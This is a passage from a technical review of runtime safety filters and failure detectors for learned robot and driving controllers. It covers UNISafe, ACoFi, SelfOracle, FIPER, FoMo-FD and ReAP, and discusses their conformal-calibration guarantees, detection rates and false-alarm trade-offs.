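This margin is negative if the latent shows a known failure or if the step that led to it was too uncertain. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a safety value. Without discounting, it satisfies

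$$V_t = \min\big\{\tilde\ell_t,\ \max_a V_{t+1}\big\},$$

so it equals the worst margin the robot will meet even if it does its best to stay safe. If the margins along the best imagined path are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the value is −0.2. This minimum matters for hallucinations. One very uncertain step into a hazard makes the value negative, and the ordinary scene that the model predicts afterwards cannot raise it again.

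During operation, UNISafe accepts the proposed action if its uncertainty is at most $\epsilon$ and the predicted next latent has a high enough value. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy trained to keep the value high. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot stops so that a person can take over.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

UNISafe's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold $\epsilon$. In the car task where no training trajectory entered the hazard, it correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, accuracy on unsafe states fell to 43%, and when they lowered it by 0.3, accuracy on safe states fell to 85%.

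They set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories held out of training. For a task with the block-stacking game Jenga, they used 30. For each trajectory, they computed the uncertainty at every step and found the level that at most 10% of the steps exceeded. They took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold, because 0.9 × 31 is 27.9, which rounds up to 28.

This reasoning uses only ranks. If a new trajectory comes from the same conditions as the other 30, its level is equally likely to fall in any of the 31 places in the ranking, so it has a 28/31 chance, or about 90%, of being no higher than the threshold. Formally, this assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new trajectories would not change their joint distribution.

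This guarantee allows many false alarms. A familiar trajectory of 200 steps stays within the limit even if 20 of its steps exceed the threshold, and about one familiar trajectory in ten may go over that limit. The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that Seo and colleagues might have collected. Across sets of 30 trajectories, the true figure has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With the 500 trajectories and 95% target that they used for the car, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

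The calculation uses no unfamiliar trajectories, so it cannot limit the number of misses. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. With the same calibration data, the filter would detect every step in a new kind of hazard if those steps scored 2, and miss every step if they scored 0.5.

### Blocks in simulation and a real tower

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated Franka robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling. The table gives the results of 1,000 attempts. All the filters used the same training data, and the last column gives the average percentage of actions that the filter replaced.

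| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe with density of latent and action | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

The uncertainty score reduced failures from 30% to 20% without reducing success. Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of attempts. Separating disagreement from randomness mainly helped the robot finish its task.

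A real Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. Fewer replays failed with UNISafe than with the filter that detected only known failures. When they changed the colour of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot continued. When they changed the scene much more, even the fallback action was too uncertain and the robot stopped. The uncertainty thus depended on whether the model could still predict the scene consistently.

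Seo and colleagues warn that their ensemble is separate from the world model, so it may not represent the world model's own uncertainty.

### Why the first step matters most

The earlier result from Berger and colleagues, that disagreement shrank while errors grew, applies to long rollouts. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar rollouts. When the model instead received a new image at every step and predicted only the next one, its errors started large but shrank. Disagreement is therefore more useful for judging the next step than the end of a long plan.

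UNISafe's minimum gives some protection because an early uncertain step still counts, but it does not help if every step looks certain. Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar starting states by highest ensemble disagreement, so their experiment could not show how often a model is wrong while its ensemble agrees from the start.

### Confidence learned from past errors

An ensemble of large video models would require too much compute, since each can have billions of parameters. In their method, C³, Mei and colleagues instead train one small network, called a probe, alongside the video model. The probe uses the model's internal features and the robot's action to predict the probability that each element of the generated latent video is within a chosen distance of its true value.

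During training the true video is available, so each element has a label $y$, 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 if not. One version of C³ minimises the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence. For predictions that are accurate 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30. Any confidence above or below the true accuracy rate gives a higher average loss.

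On held-out recordings of robot arms, the stated confidence matched the actual accuracy well, and heat maps marked a carrot that the model had wrongly generated in the gripper. But a well-calibrated score can still fail to pick out errors. If 70% of all elements are accurate, a probe that returns 0.7 for every element is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the accurate elements from the errors. The correlation between confidence and error was negative, as it should be, for both versions, but it was weak (−0.17) for the version that lets users choose the accuracy limit, compared with −0.37 for the version with one fixed limit.

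Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments on the gripper. The heat maps in the paper mark many of the regions the model predicted badly. But the calibration guarantee covers only data like the training data. In a new scene the probe has to extrapolate, as MOPO's uncertainty estimate does.

### When all the networks agree on the wrong answer

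An ensemble can also fail where it has plenty of data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

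This happens because the ensemble can receive the same latent and steering command from a car in the zone as from a car in training. If the training car moved 5 cm per step, all the networks predict 5 cm, but the car in the zone moves 7.5 cm. Unless the model's memory reflects the higher speed, adding networks will not help, because they all learned the old dynamics. The score measures whether the training data covered the situation, and here they did, but under different physics.

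Only the next observation can reveal this error. The simplest check is whether the situation has turned out less safe than expected. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a method called ACoFi. Before a step, the filter estimates the safety of the proposed action, $Q_t$. After the next image, it computes an updated estimate, $R_t$. The score is $\max(Q_t - R_t, 0)$, so only overestimates of safety count. The filter adds a high quantile of past scores, $q_t$, to the safety level that the next action must reach.

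The level of that quantile changes after every step. ACoFi uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile, with

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. This rule is called adaptive conformal inference. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a learning rate $\lambda$ of 0.05, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, and the filter then switches to the fallback policy whatever the safety estimate is.

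Unlike ordinary conformal calibration, this rule doesn't assume that new data resemble old data. With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from 20% by at most $17/T$. This limit is weak for a short task, since the share could still be as high as 37% after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it could be as high as 21.7%.

In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 steps violating the safety constraint, compared with 36 for ACoFi. The two reached about the same number of goals, 1.16 and 1.20. The unfiltered controller reached 5.92 goals but spent 287 steps in violation. These violations are measured by the same learned safety value that the filter uses, so they are weaker evidence than a count of collisions. Huriot and colleagues add that ACoFi does not certify the fallback policy as safe.

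In the slippery zone, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. The updated safety estimate was no lower than the first, and both came from a function trained in the old world model. ACoFi receives real images, but it uses them to compare that function's estimates with each other.

### Planning for the worst nearby latent

Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent and the inferred one, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. This distance rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. Latent surprise compares the same two latents as probability distributions.

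Their filter applies adaptive conformal inference to the past distances to obtain a radius $q_{t+1}$. It then replaces the safety value of the next predicted latent with the lowest value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_z V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le \min(q_{t+1}, q_{\max})$$

Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.5, the value falls by 1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, the worst value is 0.4 and the filter accepts the action. With a radius of 0.4, the worst value is 0.1 and the fallback policy takes over. In the car task, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the obstacle.

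The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from including latents that correspond to no possible scene. Cao and Bansal set it by conformal calibration on recorded trajectories. The search radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most conservative before it has collected any errors.

Their theorem combines both kinds of calibration. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

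$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps allowed above the cap within a calibration trajectory, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of trajectories allowed to break that rule. On the real robot, $\alpha$ was 0.2, and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ were both 0.25. For a run of 300 steps, or 20 seconds at the robot's 15 steps per second, the theorem guarantees only that the true latent is outside the search region on at most 51% of steps, with a probability of at least 75%.

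The theorem also assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which is least plausible in a novel environment. If the errors there stay above $q_{\max}$, the radius cannot grow to cover them. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the fallback actions can also break exchangeability and that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### A vase and a tomato

The experimental evidence is stronger than the guarantee. In one simulated task, a Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and a filter that detects only known failures. Their filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. When they created mismatches by delaying the images or changing the length of the model's time step, their filter still had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

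UNISafe achieved this partly because it often classified the scene as unfamiliar, switched to the fallback policy and never finished the task. So the score that had hardly reacted to the slippery zone was too sensitive here. Cao and Bansal suspect that networks disagree more often in tasks with many contacts and a larger choice of actions.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories with each of the four filters in each of three conditions, making 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed trajectories. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many, while the other two rescued few. When images were delayed by ten steps, the best of the other filters rescued half as many as Cao and Bansal's. A delayed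 image looks familiar, which may be why UNISafe's score changed so little.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 available. The actions in the replays were fixed in advance, so this test could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled as it did in simulation. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive because it becomes more cautious only after a bad forecast.

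### The block that the encoder left out

Latent prediction error is only as reliable as the encoder. If the model predicts floor and the encoder gives lava the same code as floor, both latent prediction error and latent surprise stay at zero. The safety value is also the one for floor, so searching a small region around that code may not help.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured such an omission in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulated maze, a planner steers a ball past a block that is visible in the camera image. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In the planner's world model, the typical distance between the two latents of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The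 block was not new to the model, since every training episode contained one. But the model was trained to predict its next latent, which does not require it to keep information about the block.

No signal computed from those latents could reliably reveal where the block is. An image decoded from them could not show the block in the right place either. Reconstruction error might therefore rise while latent prediction error stays at zero, but only if the model had a decoder, which it lacks, and the block were large enough to affect the average error.

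The missing information also makes a filter refuse safe actions. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter must accept both or refuse both. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent-action pairs into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the collision.

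They compared the planner's latent with two alternatives, one from a world model trained on safety labels as well as prediction and one from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They built a classifier on each latent and calibrated it on 598 known dangerous actions. To miss at most 2% of dangerous actions, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. This calibration limits how many dangerous actions are missed but not how many safe ones are refused, which is the reverse of UNISafe's.

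| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 0.302 | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.39 |
| Trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 0.318 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.72 |

All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions, as intended. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most collisions in the data were with walls, and the ball's position and speed help to predict those, so the filter's low miss rate on walls offset its high miss rate on the block. A guarantee on the average miss rate does not extend to each kind of hazard.

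Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall collisions, largely because they stopped the ball short of most goals.

These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder also learned from thousands of labelled collisions with the same walls and the same kind of block. The bound on misses does not apply to a hazard that nobody has labelled.

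## How are learned controllers monitored in robots and vehicles?

In many robots and vehicles, a network with no world model turns camera images directly into steering commands or arm movements, often after learning from human demonstrations. To monitor such a network, engineers have to add a separate detector, and two early projects used an autoencoder.

### Autoencoders on a robot and in a driving simulator

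*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a camera-guided robot that could navigate with a fast neural network or a slower, safe method. In familiar types of environment, it used the network and travelled 50% faster than with the safe method. When an autoencoder indicated that an image was novel, the robot went back to the safe method. It could then safely collect images of the new place to train the network further.

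Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles and similar methods would give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They argued that an autoencoder would let engineers deploy the network anywhere without worrying whether its training was appropriate. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because an autoencoder can reconstruct some inputs far from its training data.

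Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether reconstruction error could warn of crashes. Their monitor, SelfOracle, trains an autoencoder on images of normal driving and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the resulting errors. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and reads the threshold from the curve. In one example, the fitted curve had an average error of 0.038 and gave a threshold of 0.065 for a 1% false alarm rate. SelfOracle compares the average of several recent errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

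The tests covered three driving networks on three simulated tracks, in normal conditions and with darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded over 60 seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms. DeepRoad, the competing method, compares features of each image with those of training images.

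| Detector | AUROC | Crashes and road departures detected | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Network that predicts the frame from earlier ones | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
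| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a 1% false alarm rate, but the detailed results do not support that combination. The stricter threshold reduced false alarms in normal conditions to 0.2% and detection to 56%.

The fifth detector in the table uses prediction error instead of reconstruction error. Its AUROC was almost the same as the variational autoencoder's, but it detected far fewer crashes because its threshold was too high. Rain and darkness change most of the image, which favours any score that averages over pixels. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well these scores detect small hazards such as the lava tile.

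In altered conditions, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms came before a crash or road departure. Many of the others were probably responses to real changes in the weather that the car could handle. The same problem affects the claim that SelfOracle can give six seconds' warning. Stocco and colleagues caution that their tracks contained anomalies almost continuously, so an early alarm may have been a response to the rain rather than to anything specific to the coming crash.

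*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that its autoencoder shares a training set with the driving network but receives no information about what happens inside it. The autoencoder therefore cannot detect whether the driving network can handle a particular new scene. The study compares SelfOracle with ThirdEye, which uses internal information from the driving network, and with estimates of the network's uncertainty.

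### A new scene is not the same as a failure

A policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at a task, and a perfect novelty detector raises an alarm in every unfamiliar scene and no others.

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | 60 attempts, no alarm | 10 attempts, missed |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | 20 attempts, false alarm | 10 attempts, detected |

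The detector identifies novelty perfectly, but it misses half the failures, and two-thirds of its alarms are false. Improving its novelty detection therefore can't help. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected (50%) and the share of successes without an alarm (75%), is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for random alarms.

Learned controllers often fail in familiar conditions. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 250 demonstrations of picking up a needle in simulation. It succeeded in only 10 of 20 attempts in undisturbed scenes.

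False alarms in unfamiliar scenes are common too. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that measures how far an observation is from clusters of familiar ones. It flagged 76% of the successful runs, some of which included objects with new sizes or positions.

Novelty is still useful evidence of failure. A robot that drops a block in a familiar scene soon faces an arrangement it has rarely encountered. In the experiments by Römer and colleagues, the average novelty score was higher for failures under familiar conditions than for successes under unfamiliar ones. The practical problem is distinguishing the two in a single run, early enough for the warning to be useful.

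### Watching the planned actions

Römer and colleagues combine novelty with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Their monitor, FIPER, works with policies that generate a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk, and can generate many different chunks for the same observation.

FIPER measures novelty with two small networks that receive the policy's internal representation of the observation. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. A large difference between their outputs suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Unlike an autoencoder, this method does not reconstruct the image.

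To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks and computes the entropy of the planned positions at each step. Variance would be misleading because it can be higher for two clear plans than for samples with no clear plan. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on either side, and half the samples place it at −1 and half at 1. The variance is 1. If ten samples are instead spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, the variance is only 0.33. Entropy is higher for the scattered samples (ln 10, or 2.30) than for the two clear plans (ln 2, or 0.69).

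FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, so developers need no examples of failure.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for action entropy alone, 0.67 for novelty alone and 0.69 for the best competing method. Its accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. On average, FIPER detected a failure after 30% of the task's maximum time. Novelty alone was faster, at 18%, but raised more false alarms.

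The next table compares requiring both signals (AND) with requiring either (OR), using three kinds of threshold for each rule. A constant threshold uses the highest score in each calibration run, a band follows the usual course of the score over a run, and a step-by-step threshold uses only the scores at that step.

| Rule and threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
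|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, step by step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| AND, band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND, constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| OR, step by step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| OR, band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR, constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Requiring both signals before raising an alarm removed many false alarms but still detected most failures. The OR rule with step-by-step thresholds detected every failure almost immediately because it raised an alarm in nearly every run.

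Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms for the band and constant thresholds, but not for the step-by-step threshold used for FIPER's main results. Even the AND rule with a band had 16% false alarms, although the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. The guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but the test also included successful runs in unfamiliar ones. The researchers also used the same runs to train the novelty networks and calibrate the thresholds, which the proof does not allow. Finally, they chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results across the test tasks, so all the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

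### Erratic actions and stalled progress

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, which uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and lack of progress. One of them, STAC, looks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. Suppose a policy plans eight actions, carries out four and plans again. The last four actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. If the old plan passes a cup on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the mismatch is large.

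A robot pushing against a jammed drawer may produce consistent plans and still make no progress. Sentinel therefore uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, to check progress. Like FIPER, Sentinel needs no examples of failure.

Römer and colleagues tested STAC without the vision-language model and found an average balanced accuracy of 0.68. It did well on the chair (0.88) but not on sorting blocks (0.48). They point out that STAC often mistakes a policy's choice between two good plans for uncertainty. STAC also sums its score over the whole run, and failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so the total may exceed the threshold mainly because time has passed, and the alarm comes late. They also object that vision-language models are slow and can report an error only once it is visible. These delays matter less for a stalled robot, which may have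 time to wait for an answer.

### A world model as a reference for another policy

A separate world model can check what happens after the policy acts. Huang and colleagues built such a monitor, FoMo-FD, for policies that control the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. They trained its world model only on successful demonstrations.

FoMo-FD compresses each camera image into a latent of 2,048 numbers. Its world model receives four past latents and the next four commanded actions, and represents the distribution of the latent at the end of those actions. The model uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into data through a continuous series of small changes. FoMo-FD runs this process backwards, from the observed latent to the noise that would have produced it. With $\hat\epsilon$ for this noise and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation used in training, the score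 is

$$r = \lVert \hat\epsilon / \sigma \rVert^2.$$

If the observed latent is a normal result of the actions and the model is accurate, the score should be about 2,048, because each of the 2,048 numbers contributes 1 on average. An abnormal result should correspond to more extreme noise and a higher score.

The threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs. With this conformal calibration, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

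The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two real ones with synthetic tissue. The test included 80 successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds. The researchers induced 230 of the failures, and the other 90 occurred naturally. The table gives the results for a camera at the robot's wrist, though the two detectors based only on actions do not use a camera view themselves.

| Score | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
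|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Prediction error of the same world model | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Uncertainty of the same world model | 4.1% | 0% |
| Likelihood of the observation (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Novelty networks, adapted from FIPER | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Action entropy, adapted from FIPER | 29.4% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
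| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The poor result for prediction error is surprising because it comes from the same world model as the best score. Huang and colleagues suggest that comparing the outcome with a single forecast penalises normal variation. For example, if tissue can fold to the left or the right, a forecast in the middle is wrong either way. A threshold high enough to accept both folds may also accept real failures. A bad threshold does not explain the difference, because choosing the thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms per task raised detection by prediction error only to 29.1%, compared with 96.9% for FoMo-FD.

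Including the commanded actions helped most with frozen cameras. FoMo-FD detected 9 of 10 of these failures, compared with 2 without the actions and 1 for the observation-likelihood score. A frozen image looks normal, but it should have changed after the robot moved. The researchers note that a simple dedicated check could also detect a frozen camera. The actions also helped when the robot did not move as the policy had instructed. In the needle task, FoMo-FD detected all 20 of these failures, compared with 11 without the actions.

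FoMo-FD's performance depended heavily on the camera's position. With a fixed camera further away, it detected only 46.2% of failures, slightly fewer than the observation-likelihood score. It did especially badly when the needle started in an unusual place, detecting 3 of 20 failures, while the likelihood score detected 19. FoMo-FD checks whether the latest change is normal given the recent past, so it can miss a scene that was already abnormal. Raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold detected 64.1% of failures with the fixed camera, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs. This rule can therefore work well when each detector rarely raises false alarms.

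The results for the competing methods need some caution because FIPER's two parts are scored separately, without its usual windows and AND rule. The vision-language model has 8 billion parameters and was not trained for the task, so its score is weak evidence about larger or specially trained models. Huang and colleagues did not test reconstruction error, and Römer and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison.

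### Robots with two arms and inspection robots

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several other monitors that use world models. One, for two-armed robots, runs a probabilistic model in the latent space of an existing tokenizer and treats the model's uncertainty as a sign of failure. Huang and colleagues adapted a score of this type for their own model, and it detected only 4.1% of failures. But they estimated uncertainty from the spread of 16 sampled forecasts, whereas the original method predicts it directly, so their result does not measure the original system's performance.

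A monitor for inspection robots, also in the survey, uses conformal thresholds to classify a run as a success, a known kind of failure or something unfamiliar. The robot might then retry after a known failure and ask a person about an unfamiliar one.

### Learning from failures and looking ahead

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current image. Another predicts how the robot's next actions will change the latent state, and the monitor estimates the risk of that predicted state before the robot moves. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high.

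The developers label only the outcome of each run. Every step of a successful run has a target risk of 0, while the target in a failed run rises steadily from 0 to 1. Halfway through a failed run, the target is 0.5 even if the robot makes its first mistake much later. This saves people from marking the moment of each error, but the labels are inaccurate for many steps.

The next table compares ReAP with FIPER and SAFE-MLP, which also learns from failed runs but uses the policy's internal features. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy, then the average alarm time as a fraction of the run, with missed failures counted as 1. The rows are four robot policies tested on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-10 and RoboTwin.

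| Policy and tasks | ReAP | FIPER | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.770, 0.326 | 0.808, 0.812 | 0.687, 0.641 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.865, 0.395 | 0.866, 0.518 | 0.869, 0.378 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.785, 0.306 | 0.815, 0.493 | 0.668, 0.605 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.779, 0.592 | 0.597, 0.590 | 0.559, 0.719 |

ReAP led in all four settings on the paper's main measure, which rewards both accuracy and early alarms. But its balanced accuracy was higher than FIPER's in only one setting, and its main advantage in the other three was earlier detection.

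The predictor depends on the proposed actions. When the developers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy on the OpenVLA runs fell from 0.764 to 0.665. In the surgical results, removing the actions also reduced detection.

On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.900 for stacking plates and 0.800 for picking up cubes. FIPER scored 0.513, 0.759 and 0.800 on the same recordings. ReAP had examples of failures from the same policies and tasks, which FIPER does not use, so the comparison does not show that ReAP's design is better. It also does not show how ReAP would handle a kind of failure missing from its training data.

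ReAP also runs faster than FIPER. Its predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67, for a total of 81, while FIPER and the policy together took 225, mainly because FIPER has to sample many action chunks.

### What the robot does after an alarm

A good detection score does not prove that an alarm would prevent a failure. Liu, Qing and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on a real robot but did not use them to change what the robot did. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. For a dropped needle the delay was 0.44 seconds, by which time the needle had already left the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from making things worse, but it still has to recover the needle.

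Richter and Roy used the alarm to switch a real robot from its network to a safe method. The safe method kept the robot moving, so a false alarm only slowed it down. If the robot travels at 1 m/s with the safe method and 1.5 m/s with the network, false alarms over a fifth of the distance reduce its average speed to 1.36 m/s, which is still 36% faster than with the safe method alone.

Other systems change behaviour more gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a simulated agent was more cautious in avoiding unfamiliar pedestrians than one that ignored its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues describe robots that abandon the rest of an action chunk when its predicted and actual results diverge, and others that return to an earlier stage of the task. These responses work only if the robot can still continue from some state, which may be impossible after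 it has spilled a drink or torn tissue.

Stopping and asking a person is simpler, and the latent safety filter UNISafe does this when even its fallback action is too uncertain. But stopping can be unsafe, for example in fast traffic, and people have limited time. SelfOracle's false alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window would produce about 55 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. The stricter threshold would reduce this to two or three, but the monitor would then miss 44% of crashes and road departures instead of 23%.

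False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with the rates of FIPER's best version, 91% detection and 35% false alarms, would detect about nine failures and interrupt about 346 successful runs. A monitor with FoMo-FD's rates for the wrist camera would detect about ten failures and interrupt about 25 successful runs. FIPER's false-alarm rate would probably be lower in a workplace where most scenes were familiar, because its test included many altered scenes.

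Whether those interruptions are worthwhile depends on how serious a failure is. If each alarm takes a minute of someone's time and every detected failure is prevented, the alarms from the version of FIPER in this example would take about 356 minutes. If a failure takes 20 minutes to repair, the one undetected failure would bring the total to about 375 minutes, while all ten failures would take only 200 minutes without a monitor. If a failure takes 100 minutes to repair, the monitor reduces the total from 1,000 minutes to about 450. Römer and colleagues likewise suggest using the more sensitive OR rule when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive objects.
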